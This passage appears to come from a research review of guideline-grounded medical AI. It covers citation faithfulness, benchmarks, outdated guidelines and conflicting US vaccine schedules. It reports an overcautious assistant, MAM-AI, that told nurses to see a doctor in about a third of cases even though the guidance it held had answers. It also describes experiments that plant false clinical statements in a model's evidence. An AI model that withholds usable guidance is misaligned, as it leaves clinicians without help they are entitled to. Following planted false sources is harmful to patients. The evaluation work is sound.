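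The planting study would also have missed much of the problem in MedAgent-R1. Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages, told it to use nothing else, and discarded any answer with an uncited sentence. They would therefore have discarded answers in which an agent added uncited figures from memory.

Search-R1, one of the three agents, appears in both studies. On medical questions, 25.2% of its claims were uncited or unsupported, compared with 17.7% for the original Qwen model with ordinary retrieval. In the planting test on Natural Questions, the two models had about the same planting rate. Search-R1's training on general questions may explain part of the medical gap, but the comparison shows that a model can make more uncited or unsupported claims while its planting rate hardly changes.

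### Removing the evidence

Removing the evidence tests more directly whether it shaped the answer. In one run, Chen and colleagues replaced everything their agents retrieved with passages from unrelated questions, and in another they replaced it with a note that the search had found nothing.

| Training | Normal accuracy | Irrelevant evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 69.6% | 61.3% | 57.9% |
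| Then rewards for correct answers | 74.6% | 69.4% | 67.8% |
| Then gated rewards | 75.1% | 58.5% | 54.6% |

With irrelevant evidence, accuracy fell by 5.2 points for the agent rewarded only for correct answers and by 16.6 points for the gated agent. These drops may be slightly off, because the normal scores match the averages on the full exams, while the scores with irrelevant evidence appear to come from a sample of 800 questions. This hardly affects the comparison between the two agents, since their normal accuracy was almost the same. With irrelevant evidence, the agent rewarded only for correct answers got 555 of the 800 questions right, and the gated agent got 468.

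The gated agent therefore relied more on what it retrieved, even though the reward only required its claims to be supported. Still, it kept nearly three-quarters of its normal score with no evidence, so it could probably have answered most of the questions without its sources. A low rate of unsupported claims does not rule this out.

When an agent depends more on the sources it retrieves, a failed search also lowers its accuracy more. Some of the lost accuracy may reflect caution rather than error, because the agent was instructed to report when the evidence was insufficient. Such a report would count as wrong on an exam, but a doctor might prefer it to a confident answer from memory.

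Documents can also change an answer without being cited. In a study of medical retrieval, Kim and colleagues listed the points that each answer should contain and compared answers with and without retrieved passages. When GPT-4o retrieved and cited evidence for a point, its answers included 66.8% of such points, compared with 63.7% without retrieval. When it retrieved the evidence but did not cite it, the share fell from 63.2% to 58.8%. The model left out points that it had made without any documents, perhaps because it focused on other passages. This is only an association, since a model is more likely to cite a passage when it makes the point that the passage supports. But a doctor who checked every citation would not notice a missing point.

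### Planting false evidence

Ahmed and colleagues tested HEG-TKG, their system for rare nerve and muscle diseases, by adding 15 false statements to its evidence. Some swapped the antibodies of two similar diseases, and others gave the wrong first-choice treatment. The answers remained correct in 12 cases, mixed true and false information in one, and followed the false statement in two. The team reports this as 80% resistance, but with so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 93%.

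Both failures concerned treatment. One planted statement was that corticosteroids are harmful in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where they are standard treatment. The other recommended corticosteroids for Guillain-Barré syndrome and dismissed immunoglobulin, which works. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but treatment is where doctors most need guidelines.

Ahmed and colleagues attribute the resistance to the model's own knowledge and call it a safety net. If they are right, the resistance also suggests that the model can disregard its sources. This can help or harm a patient, depending on whether the source or the model's memory is correct.

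| Situation | Model follows the source | Model follows its memory |
|---|---|---|
| The source is wrong and the memory is right | Wrong answer, supported by the citation | Right answer, contradicted by the source |
| The source is new and the memory is out of date | Right answer, supported by the citation | Wrong answer, contradicted by the source |
| The source and the memory agree | Same answer | Same answer |

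All 15 planted statements were false, so the experiment covers only the first row. A better test would also include true changes that the model could not have learned in training, such as a lower dose in a new edition. A system that rejected 80% of the errors and 80% of the true changes would be ignoring its sources, while one that rejected 80% of the errors but only 10% of the true changes would be telling them apart, which would be a safety feature.

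The model may not have relied on its memory in all 12 cases. HEG-TKG supplies an average of about 181 links from its graph per case. If the correct links remained next to the false one, the model could have followed them instead. Separating the two explanations would require removing the correct evidence as well.

If memory did produce the correct answers, this undermines the team's claim that a doctor can trace every statement to the stored evidence. Ahmed and colleagues also report that all 15 errors were detectable because a doctor could trace each to its source. But a doctor would detect an error this way only if they were suspicious enough to check the source and the mistake was apparent from it. If the guideline itself contained the error, checking it would confirm the wrong answer.

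*Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) reports much less resistance. The researchers gave models altered medical evidence, some of which conflicted with basic safety or common sense. The models tended to follow it anyway, and their answers expressed uncertainty less often. A model with additional medical training was no more sensitive to the changes. The results may differ from HEG-TKG's because Ahmed and colleagues planted single false statements about well-known features of six diseases, about which a model has plenty of other information.

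Together, the two experiments suggest that whether a model follows a source or its memory depends on how well its training covered the subject and how much of the evidence supports the same answer. This is a problem in clinical use because doctors are most likely to need a guideline when a recommendation is new, and a model may keep repeating the old advice if that advice appeared often in its training data. For a drug that rarely appeared there, the model may follow whatever the search returns.

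### Copying the guideline word for word

A designer can avoid part of this problem by not letting the model write the clinical text. In *SafeLLM*, Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested a system that chooses one guideline and gives the model that guideline's text with numbered lines. The model replies with the numbers of the relevant lines, and ordinary software copies those lines into the answer.

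This design guarantees that the wording comes from the source. If someone changed a corvaxaban dose in the guideline from 10 mg to 5 mg and the model selected the same line, the answer would also change to 5 mg, whatever dose the model had learned in training.

Three clinicians from the research team reviewed the answers to 96 questions about acute care, based on short guidelines from a London hospital. They rated 92 of the answers relevant. No answer had a major omission, and eight had minor ones. Sixty had about the right amount of material, and 28 contained unnecessary material, six of them to excess. The answers averaged 109 words, compared with 39 for the reference answers.

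When the researchers asked for the smallest safe set of sentences instead, the answers were less than half as long, but 16 of the 96 had major omissions. An exact quotation can still leave out an important sentence. Information can also be missing from the text given to the model. One answer about kidney stones left out a criterion on stone size and position, which the guideline gave in a table.

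The method works less well with long documents. On national guidelines from the English health body NICE, which averaged about 5,200 words, GPT-5-mini selected so many lines that its answers averaged 441 words, compared with 28 for the reference answers. Answers that long may save a doctor with a patient waiting little time over searching the guideline directly.

For these documents, Ive and colleagues had more success with a method they call JuniorDoc. One model drafts an answer from memory, and another selects guideline sentences that support, add to or correct it. The selected sentences contained 95% to 97% of the medical terms in the reference answers, depending on the model, compared with 85% to 94% for line selection. Even so, the selections averaged between 96 and 193 words.

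JuniorDoc drafts an answer first and finds the source afterwards, the same order as in post-rationalisation. But the reader gets the guideline's sentences instead of the draft, so a wrong dose in the draft can't appear in the answer unless the guideline also contains it. The model's memory can still influence which sentences it selects. A draft that says 10 mg might lead it to the passage on blood clots in the leg, where 10 mg is correct, and away from the passage on atrial fibrillation. Researchers could test this by putting wrong doses into the drafts and counting how often the model still selected the sentence with the right dose.

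## Applying a guideline to a particular patient

One exam question that Hosseinian and colleagues gave January Mirror is about a woman who is 14 weeks pregnant and needs drug treatment for gestational diabetes, which is high blood sugar that develops in pregnancy. She has a phobia of needles, and when she had the condition in an earlier pregnancy, she skipped her insulin. She developed pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication that raises blood pressure, and gave birth early.

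GPT-5.2 chose insulin, explaining that it is the standard drug in pregnancy because it doesn't cross the placenta, and suggested teaching the woman's partner to give the injections. Mirror chose metformin, the exam's answer, which comes as a tablet. It cited American Diabetes Association guidance that metformin is acceptable when insulin isn't feasible.

Hosseinian and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's answer as "rigid application" of a general guideline. That seems a little harsh, because the answer took the patient's needle phobia into account and included a way around it. Whether this would work depends on whether she fears all needles or only injecting herself, and on whether her partner is home when she needs a dose. A doctor could ask her about both, which isn't possible with an exam question. The researchers acknowledge that their test leaves out patients' preferences.

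Guidelines can support either answer, because the general rule favours insulin and the exception allows metformin. A citation checker would approve a suitable reference for either. The two systems differed on whether this woman met the condition for the exception, which the panel that wrote the guideline could not have assessed.

### Recognising a recommendation and using it

The models that Tan and colleagues tested could recognise most recommendations when a conversation contained them. In a second test, the researchers cut each conversation off just before the clinician applied the recommendation and had the model write the next reply. An automatic judge rated the share of replies that agreed with the guideline at between 21.8% for Llama3-8B and 63.2% for GPT-5. Even GPT-5's score was below the lowest score for recognising recommendations, which was 71.1%.

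Part of this gap comes from how the tests were designed. The first test gave the model the recommendation, while the second required the model to produce it in one particular reply. A model that sensibly asked about allergies first would probably have failed the second test. But the judge was sometimes too generous. For example, it gave GPT-4o credit for mentioning immunotherapy in general when the guideline recommended a specific drug, tebentafusp.

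Tan and colleagues also analysed separately 6,632 recommendations where an omission, delay or mistake could cause severe harm within hours or days. Every model recognised a larger share of these than of the full set but applied a smaller share. GPT-5's recognition rate rose from 79.5% to 86.9%, while its application rate fell from 63.2% to 61.3%. The fall is small, but ideally the application rate would be higher where mistakes are most dangerous.

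### Three levels of difficulty

Med Evidence Bench tests knowledge and application in more detail. Its source tiers keep a panel's own ratings in separate fields. In November 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported results for ten systems on its 1,536 items. Eight were general-purpose models. The other two, OpenEvidence and the Chinese system Baichuan-M4, were built for medicine.

| Level | What the system receives | Items | Scores |
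|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline knowledge | A multiple-choice question about a named guideline | 319 | 0.975 to 0.997 |
| Standard scenarios | A short case with a stated question and only the facts needed | 852 | 0.292 to 0.658 |
| Real laboratory cases | A full laboratory report, with little background and no stated problem | 365 | 0.182 to 0.447 |

For the two open-ended levels, physicians broke down the answer they expected into separate criteria, each worth a number of points. They also listed safety-critical errors, such as misusing a threshold or altering a test result. The score is

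score = points earned on items without a safety-critical error / all points available

Suppose two cases are worth 10 points each. A system earns 6 points on the first and 8 on the second, but makes one of the listed errors in the second. The second case then earns 0 points, so the score is 6/20, or 0.30, instead of 14/20, or 0.70.

The weakest of the ten systems answered 311 of the 319 questions on guideline knowledge correctly, and the strongest answered 318. Their performance varied widely when they were given a case, so differences in guideline knowledge can't explain much of that variation.

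For the real cases, Zhao and colleagues scored each stage separately. In one case, about a patient with fatty liver disease, the system has to pick out the relevant results from the report and calculate an index of liver scarring. It then has to find the rule that gives the cut-offs for that index, assign the patient to a risk group, and recommend what to do next.

| Stage | Mean score | Lowest to highest |
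|---|---|---|
| Finding the clinical information | 0.770 | 0.583 to 0.880 |
| Calculating | 0.392 | 0.191 to 0.624 |
| Matching the findings to evidence | 0.165 | 0.090 to 0.344 |
| Applying the evidence | 0.366 | 0.207 to 0.702 |
| Recommending next steps | 0.160 | 0.082 to 0.246 |

These stage scores don't include the penalty that reduces a whole item's score to zero, so that penalty can't be the main reason for the low results. The systems also made few of the listed errors, with a mean score of 0.955 for avoiding them.

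Every system scored higher for applying evidence than for matching it, even though a doctor has to find a rule before applying it. This is because an answer had to state the rule and name a source to earn the matching points, while the prompt asked only for an interpretation of the case. A system could put the patient in the right risk group and still lose those points. The matching score of 0.165 therefore partly measures how often systems name their sources without being asked, and doesn't show that they find the right evidence only one time in six.

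The score for recommendations was just as low, although it doesn't depend on naming a source. The prompt may have lowered this score too, because it asked for an interpretation of a report and didn't clearly ask for a plan. Even so, GPT-5.6-sol, the best system at this stage, earned less than a quarter of the points. Nobody has measured how many points a practising doctor would earn, and physicians writing a marking scheme at leisure may well list more steps than a colleague would write down in a clinic.

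Baichuan-M4 had the highest score for matching evidence (0.344) and the lowest for recommending next steps (0.082). It is only one system, but its results show that a system can be the best at matching evidence and give the least of the advice physicians want. Its ranking also changed with the level, from first on standard scenarios (0.658) to second on real cases (0.374), while OpenEvidence rose from seventh (0.363) to first (0.447).

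### How far to trust these scores

When Zhao and colleagues asked two of the models for concise, ordinary and detailed answers, scores rose by about 0.058 for every extra 1,000 characters. Adjusting for length lowered OpenEvidence's score on real cases from 0.447 to 0.424 but left the ranking on those cases unchanged. The adjustment is rough because it applies a slope estimated from two models to all ten.

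The language may matter more. All the questions were in Chinese, the patients came from China, and most of the evidence came from Chinese guidelines and consensus statements. An answer that followed an equivalent international guideline might have received no credit. OpenEvidence, which began with American material, may have lost points this way. Zhao and colleagues also used OpenEvidence through its website but most of the other systems through programming interfaces, and they submitted each item only once.

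The drop from one level to the next doesn't measure difficulty alone, because the format changes from multiple choice to open answers and the knowledge questions name the guideline to recall. A language model marked the answers. It agreed with the majority of three physicians on 94.5% of 1,296 judgements about real cases, but nobody checked its marking of the standard scenarios. The physicians disagreed with each other most about whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, as the gestational diabetes case would suggest, so the scores for this stage are among the least certain.

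### When the right passage is in view

Zhao and colleagues did not supply the general-purpose models with guideline text, and perhaps they would have done better with it. Potluri, Rasgon and colleagues (2025), in *CARE-RAG*, tested how models reason from supplied passages, using guidance on written exposure therapy. This is a short treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder in which patients write about their trauma. The team prepared 33 questions and paired each with three sets of passages:

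- passages that contained the answer
- the same passages mixed with plausible distractors
- plausible passages without the answer

Most of the models got all 18 multiple-choice questions right. On the yes/no questions, most scored between 50% and 90%. Another model rated how well the passages supported each model's reasoning, and the average ratings ranged from 0.75 to 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1.

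Potluri and colleagues' table doesn't separate the results for the three sets of passages, so readers can't tell from it how much the irrelevant passages lowered the scores. Some of the yes/no scores are also puzzling. A score of 87.5% isn't possible with 10 questions, or with the 30 attempts that three sets of passages would require. It equals seven out of eight, so some models may have answered only eight questions.

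One small DeepSeek model answered 22% of the multiple-choice questions and none of the yes/no questions correctly, yet its reasoning had the third-highest support score in the table. Its answers may have been in the wrong format, since the scoring required exact matches. If formatting doesn't explain the low scores, the model was reaching wrong answers even though it reasoned from the right text.

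A psychologist and a psychiatrist who reviewed the answers found that the models' mistakes concerned a point on which the guidance is unclear. Many models answered that a therapist could give feedback on the patient's writing in the first session. Therapists don't usually give specific feedback at that point, but they may comment on how long the patient wrote or whether the handwriting was legible. The reviewers pointed out that a model could get this question wrong and still give suitable feedback in a real session.

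### The NICE guideline system

Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, report much better results from a retrieval system covering 300 NICE guidelines. With OpenAI's o4-mini writing the answers, the system scored 0.995 for faithfulness on 70 questions, compared with 0.348 for the same model without the retrieved text.

Faithfulness here has a narrow meaning:

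faithfulness = claims that the retrieved text supports / all claims in the answer

Leaving information out of an answer does not lower its faithfulness. One of the 70 questions asks which babies are at increased risk of significant jaundice, and the guideline lists four factors, including birth before 38 weeks and visible jaundice in the first 24 hours. An answer that mentioned only birth before 38 weeks would have perfect faithfulness, but a midwife who relied on it could miss a baby with visible jaundice in the first 24 hours.

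Seven clinicians from the National Health Service read the answers to all 70 questions. On average, each judged three of o4-mini's answers and one of GPT-4.1's unsafe. Most of the unsafe answers were incomplete, omitting, for example, some of the criteria for cancer screening. GPT-4.1's faithfulness was 0.993, marginally lower than o4-mini's, so the metric did not reflect the threefold difference in unsafe answers.

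The answer with the lowest faithfulness score was correct. The guideline on thyroid disease recommends measuring two hormones in certain adults and in children, and lists the two groups as bullet points. A line below the list adds a third hormone if the first is low. The automatic judge applied that line only to children and marked the answer down for applying it to adults. A model that writes answers could misread the layout in the same way and quote a real recommendation for the wrong patients.

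The high score is still useful evidence that a system can report what a guideline says. Lewis and colleagues did not test whether it can decide what the guideline means for a patient. Their published example questions are about guideline content, such as which tests to consider, and don't describe a particular patient. Each of the 70 questions also needed only one guideline, while a patient with diabetes, kidney disease and depression may need several.

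### Finding the guideline that fits

Choosing the relevant guideline can matter a great deal. *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes MedDEx, a system for planning cancer treatment that uses fixed rules to select the patient's clinical scenario and gives the language model only the guideline that applies. When the model received all nine guidelines, including the applicable one, agreement with the reference treatment plans fell by 15.7 percentage points. Agreement fell by 4.7 points when a language model, rather than the rules, selected the scenario.

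A search can also go wrong because of how someone words the question. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on a phone or tablet. In one comparison, two queries described the same 20-year-old pregnant woman, one using the words "severe nausea" and the other using the medical term, hyperemesis gravidarum.

The plain wording retrieved a passage on treatment, and the answer named several drugs and listed the tests to do. The medical term retrieved the definition of the condition from the same source, along with an exercise in which students had to find out the treatment. The nurse who used this more precise term got a less useful answer, which said only that the patient would receive "an antiemetic", a drug against vomiting. The small model stayed close to its sources in both answers.

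### Questions that no guideline answers

Some patients fall outside every guideline. For these patients, doctors in fields such as surgery and cancer care often look for case reports, which are published accounts of single patients. Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Cases Get Rare*, turned such reports into 639 questions. Each describes a patient who has no standard options left and asks for the next step. To make the questions less like the published reports, the team had a language model change details such as age and add illnesses that shouldn't affect the answer. Eight physicians then reviewed the questions, and the team kept only those the physicians rated realistic.

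Without any documents, GPT-5.2 gave the expected answer to 56% of the questions, and the best of three medical models answered 42% as expected. When the systems could search 53,617 case reports, GPT-5.2 again had the best result, at about 82%.

The 82% probably overstates how well this would work in a clinic, because the collection included the reports on which the questions were based. A doctor with an unusual patient will seldom find a report that matches so closely. Each expected answer is also what one team did for one patient. Physicians confirmed that it was reasonable, but a single case can't show that it was better than the alternatives, and the evidence would have very low certainty under GRADE.

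The models made mistakes even when the researchers gave them the right report. For four of the leading general-purpose models, more than 40% of these mistakes came from doing a different task from the one they were asked to do. For instance, they combined several treatments, or added later steps that the report didn't call for. Much as in the gestational diabetes case, the source was relevant, but it was hard to decide what it meant for the patient.

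If a system cited a guideline as the basis for the next step it recommended on one of these questions, the doctor should be suspicious, because the standard options had already run out.

Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers depend too heavily on guidelines and other written summaries, which are "relatively coarse" and often hide differences between patients. They want developers to train and test medical AI on records of what treatments patients received and what happened to them. Such records could show that an answer improves on a guideline, which a test that rewards agreement with guidelines can't do. But records have a serious weakness, because doctors tend to give different treatments to sicker patients, so a drug can look harmful merely because the people who took it were already more ill. Records could help most where no guideline exists, but those cases are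 often rare and so have few records.

### Whether systems say that guidance is missing

When no guideline fits, a system can say so, search other literature or answer from memory. An eye-care system described in *Guideline-grounded retrieval-augmented generation for ophthalmic clinical decision support* (2026) answers from memory. It splits a question into parts and looks for guideline pages for the parts that seem to need them. If no page is relevant enough to a part, the model answers that part without one.

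The published example is a question about dose adjustment, drug interactions and electrolyte safety. One part of the answer kept its guideline page, and the other two ended up without one. The system shows the page beside the answer, along with a record of how it handled each part. A reader who skipped that record could easily assume that the guideline backed the whole answer. The answer would also count towards a guideline citation rate.

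Designers can instruct a model to reply that it found nothing, but they rarely seem to test whether it does. Lewis and colleagues told theirs to reply "No relevant NICE guidelines were found", but they acknowledge that they did not test this. *Verifiable by Construction* also leaves this untested, because the researchers had a language model write all 222 questions from sections of the guidelines so that each would have an answer.

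In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), GPT-4.1 could decline to answer exam-style questions but never did. On altered versions of the questions, it gave a wrong answer about 40% of the time instead of abstaining. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, and newer ones may behave differently.

Another approach is to automate the decision. *Adoption, usability and perceived clinical value* (2025) describes iatroX, a British platform that searches UK guidelines first. If its confidence score is low, it extends the search to other published literature, and if the score is still below a threshold, it declines to answer. This order is sensible, provided that the score separates useful search results from useless ones.

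The MAM-AI developer tried to find such a score and failed. The best measure of similarity between question and passage ranked a relevant passage above an irrelevant one only 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a strict cut-off, the system would have discarded about three-quarters of the fully relevant passages, and most of the passages it kept would still not have been fully relevant. A system with a better search tool might do better, but a designer would have to show this for each system.

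MAM-AI also shows how too much caution can make answers less useful. With its original instructions, the model responded to 32.7% of 312 Kenyan test cases by advising the user to see a doctor, without giving the initial treatment. That advice is little help to a nurse who may be the most senior person in the building. New instructions cut the figure to 3.2% and raised the share of key facts in the answers from 14% to 28%. The share of potentially harmful answers also rose, from 12.8% to 15.7%.

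A user who is told to see a doctor also can't tell whether guidance exists. MAM-AI's collection had no relevant passage for 3.5% of the Kenyan questions and nothing specific enough to act on for another 7.1%. For the other 89%, a refusal would have withheld guidance that the collection contained.

A more useful reply would name the closest guideline and explain where it stops applying. For the 81-year-old woman with poor kidney function, the system could report that the guideline recommends corvaxaban 10 mg twice daily for adults with normal kidney function, and that it found no dose for patients like her. Her doctor would then know to check the full guideline or ask a kidney specialist before prescribing.

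## Weak, outdated and conflicting guidelines

A system that quotes a guideline accurately will repeat its weaknesses. Even if the full guideline gives a corvaxaban dose for women like this one, the panel may have had little evidence for it, and a newer edition or another country's panel may recommend a different dose.

### How much evidence recommendations rest on

Cardiology should be a favourable case because it has more large trials than most of medicine. Its main societies also label every recommendation by strength and level of evidence. Class I recommendations are strong. Level A evidence comes from several randomised trials or a pooled analysis of them, level B from a single trial or larger non-randomised studies, and level C from small studies or expert opinion.

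The latest broad count covers guidelines from 2013 to 2024. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology* reports that 34.9% of recommendations from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association (ACC/AHA) came from expert consensus alone, compared with 50.8% for the European Society of Cardiology (ESC). The review's own ACC/AHA counts, 1,261 out of 3,521, give 35.8% rather than 34.9%. "Consensus alone" may be a slight overstatement, because the review seems to include everything at level C, and some of that rests on small studies.

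Level A evidence can be very rare. *Comparison of cardiac computed tomography recommendations in recent ESC vs. ACC/AHA guidelines* found that it supported only two of the ESC's 40 recommendations on heart CT scans and two of the ACC/AHA's 54. Each set had 18 Class I (strong) recommendations, so at least 16 of them in each set rested on weaker evidence. Drug recommendations probably have stronger evidence, since companies usually have to run trials before they can sell a drug.

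The societies also differ in how carefully they develop guidelines. The 2013–2024 review scored guidelines on the "rigour of development" section of AGREE II, a standard checklist for judging guidelines. The section has eight items, each scored from 1 to 7, so totals range from 8 to 56. ACC/AHA guidelines averaged 36.2 and ESC guidelines 24.0. The largest differences were in whether panels searched for evidence systematically, set rules in advance for choosing studies, and formally assessed risk of bias. A scheme that ranks sources by document type still puts both societies' guidelines in the top tier.

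A strong recommendation on weak evidence is sometimes reasonable. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's 2021 international guideline strongly recommends giving antibiotics immediately, ideally within an hour, to adults who very probably have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence low for patients in septic shock and very low for those without shock. Sepsis can kill within hours, and a trial that made patients wait would be hard to justify, so this is the kind of special circumstance in which Guyatt allows a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence. An AI answer that reads "guidelines strongly recommend antibiotics within an hour" would be accurate, but a hospital manager who used it to set a one-hour target for every patient would want to know how weak the evidence is for those without shock.

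### How guidelines age

Recommendations based on weaker evidence also tend not to last as long. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) looked up 619 strong recommendations in the next edition of the same guideline, in *Durability of Class I American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association Clinical Practice Guideline Recommendations*. The panels had kept 80.0%, downgraded or reversed 9.2%, and dropped 10.8%. They kept 90.5% of the recommendations based on several randomised trials, but only 73.7% of those based on opinion, case studies or customary care. A dropped recommendation wasn't necessarily wrong, because a panel may leave out advice that everyone already follows.

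Most guideline changes are smaller than a reversal. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,709 revisions from 275 guideline series. About a third (541) were additions. Another 152 changed a dose or schedule, and 149 changed the strength of a recommendation or the certainty behind it. A system that cites the previous edition will often give incomplete advice, and sometimes advice that the panel has withdrawn. A citation check may miss either problem, because the old edition exists and supports the statement.

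No published test appears to count how often commercial products cite superseded guideline editions, although references usually include the edition's date. Researchers have instead tested whether models can distinguish successive versions. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, in which models gave inconsistent answers across time and letting them search did not reliably solve the problem.

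Zeng and colleagues tested 14 models by giving them an old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline, much as a search might return both editions. GPT-5 then judged whether each answer recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included everything important from the new version.

| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included the change |
|---|---|---|---|
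| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| MedGemma-27B, a medical model | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

Suppose a new edition of a guideline halves the dose of corvaxaban for people over 80 with poor kidney function. A model that reports a lower dose for everyone over 80 has recognised the change but not fully included it. Long recommendations were the hardest to include fully. For Qwen3-4B, an increase of one standard deviation in length roughly halved the odds of full inclusion.

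The last column is a strict measure because an answer can fail for a minor omission. Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers, which the team had selected to include more problem cases than usual. They judged 61 of the 144 answers that did not fully include the change to be clinically incorrect, so more than half of the incomplete answers in that sample were still acceptable. Language models also extracted and verified the revisions, so some of the errors may be in the test rather than the answers.

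Outright repetition of old advice was less common, occurring in 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's answers. The figure was 10.7% when the panel had changed a recommendation's strength or certainty, compared with 3.0% for additions, where there is usually less old advice to repeat. Telling the model to prioritise the revised evidence reduced the overall figure to 4.3%, but the share of answers that fully included the change rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. Removing superseded editions from the collection would probably help more, though the model might still reproduce their advice from training.

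### Two schedules for the same children

Guidelines from different countries can disagree for good reasons, such as different disease rates or budgets. Specifying the user's country can help with these conflicts, but it doesn't help when authorities within a country disagree, as American authorities have since 2025 about which vaccines the same children should get.

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) is a panel of outside experts that recommends vaccine policy to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The federal government began to change both the panel and the recommendations in 2025:

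- **May 2025:** After an announcement by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the federal schedule moved COVID-19 vaccination of healthy children to "shared clinical decision-making", as *Effectiveness of 2024–2025 COVID-19 Vaccines in Children in the United States* records. Under this heading, families and doctors decide case by case.
- **June 2025:** Kennedy began to appoint new ACIP members after removing all 17 existing ones.
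- **December 2025:** The CDC adopted individual decisions on hepatitis B vaccination for infants whose mothers test negative for the virus.
- **5 January 2026:** The CDC's acting director approved a new childhood schedule, which HHS's *CDC Acts on Presidential Memorandum to Update Childhood Immunization Schedule* (2026) announced. (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, the CDC's parent department.)
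- **26 January 2026:** The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society for US paediatricians, published its own schedule.

The January schedule reduced the number of immunisations recommended for all children from 17 to 11. HHS's *CDC Childhood Immunization Recommendations* lists influenza, rotavirus, COVID-19, hepatitis A, hepatitis B and meningococcal disease under shared decisions, and some of them also under high-risk groups. It also cuts the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine from two doses to one. The American Academy of Pediatrics' *AAP Releases Recommended Childhood and Adolescent Immunization Schedule for 2026* (2026) still recommends routine immunisation against 18 diseases, including respiratory syncytial virus (RSV).

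HHS based the change on a comparison with 20 other developed countries, which found that the United States recommended more childhood vaccines than any of them without achieving higher vaccination rates. HHS also cited a fall in trust in US public health from 72% to 40% between 2020 and 2024. It argues that where officials can't clearly define who will benefit from a vaccine, doctors and parents who know the child should decide. By contrast, *AAP's 2026 immunization schedule keeps routine recommendations intact* (Jenco, 2026), from the AAP's news service, describes the academy's schedule as thoroughly researched and the federal overhaul as arbitrary.

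HHS says its assessment also covered clinical evidence, but its press release and fact sheet mostly discuss other countries and public trust. Neither shows how much illness a rotavirus vaccine prevents in American infants. The change to the HPV recommendation is an exception, because HHS cites recent studies that found one dose as effective as two. The comparison with other countries can also be used to argue against the new schedule. KFF's *The New Federal Vaccine Schedule for Children* notes that the schedule makes the United States an outlier for recommending so few vaccines routinely.

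On 16 March 2026, a federal judge suspended the January schedule, the appointments of 13 ACIP members and the new panel's votes. According to Groom Law Group's *Court Stays the Updated Childhood Vaccine Recommendations*, the judge found that the plaintiffs, including the AAP, would probably prove that the government had broken the law on how agencies make decisions. The judge ruled on how officials had made the changes, not on which schedule protects children better.

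On 10 August, President Trump signed an executive order declaring a set of "Gold Standard" recommendations. The three lists in the White House's *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (2026) cover the same diseases as the suspended schedule. The order also favours replacing the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine with three separate shots once these are available in the United States.

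According to *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments* (Raymond, 2026), the government has appealed against the block on the 13 appointments but not the suspension of the schedule. At the hearing on 6 October, the chief appeals judge criticised the original order for not explaining why blocking the appointees was justified. ACIP had not met since the March ruling.

### What a citation can settle here

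Suppose a doctor asks an AI system whether a healthy four-year-old should get a flu vaccine. The system could cite at least four official documents from a single year. The oldest is ACIP's guidance for the 2025–26 season, *Prevention and Control of Seasonal Influenza with Vaccines*.

| Document | Date | Advice for a healthy four-year-old | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACIP flu guidance | August 2025 | Vaccinate every year | Written for a season that is now over |
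| CDC childhood schedule | 5 January 2026 | Shared decision | A court has suspended it |
| AAP schedule | 26 January 2026 | Vaccinate every year | Current |
| Executive order | 10 August 2026 | Shared decision | Current federal policy |

An answer could cite any of the four and pass a citation check, and most counting rules would probably record at least the first three as guidelines. The executive order is harder to classify because a public body issued it and it makes recommendations, but no guideline panel wrote it. If a system cites only one document, the doctor won't learn from the answer that the others exist. A good answer would include both positions and who holds them, and mention that a court has suspended the January schedule.

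The publisher's name doesn't reliably show whether a source is sound either. On 19 November 2025, the CDC rewrote its web page on autism and vaccines. KFF's *CDC Vaccine Panel Ends Universal Hepatitis B Recommendation* reports that the old page stated that studies had shown no link, a conclusion dozens of studies support, while the new one misleadingly claims that studies can't rule out a link. Ahmed and colleagues, who built the graph of rare nerve and muscle diseases, include the CDC among their curated sources. A rule that puts everything from the CDC in the top tier would rate both versions of the page the same.

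*Pediatricians and health officials are sidestepping Trump's CDC on vaccine advice* (Brown, 2026) describes paediatricians who now direct families away from the CDC's website and towards others, including their own. Designers of AI systems must make a similar choice when they decide what to put in a collection, and users may never learn which sources the designers chose.

No published test appears to show which schedule AI systems cite. The closest large study, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scored 5,400 answers about vaccine safety from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the scientific consensus). When users expressed no particular identity, GPT averaged 9.80 and Claude 8.44, and neither score changed much when users presented themselves as sceptics or supporters. These results are reassuring about safety claims, but an answer could state that flu vaccines are safe and still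 cite either schedule.

Staff at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia informally asked an AI system for a catch-up vaccine schedule for a six-year-old. Much of the answer was correct, but they faulted it for calling the flu vaccine optional and not recommending COVID-19 vaccination. Calling the flu vaccine optional is an error under the AAP's schedule but close to the official position under the January federal schedule. Anyone who tests AI systems on vaccine schedules has to choose an authority before marking the answers, and the scores will depend on that choice.

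### Several citations, one trial

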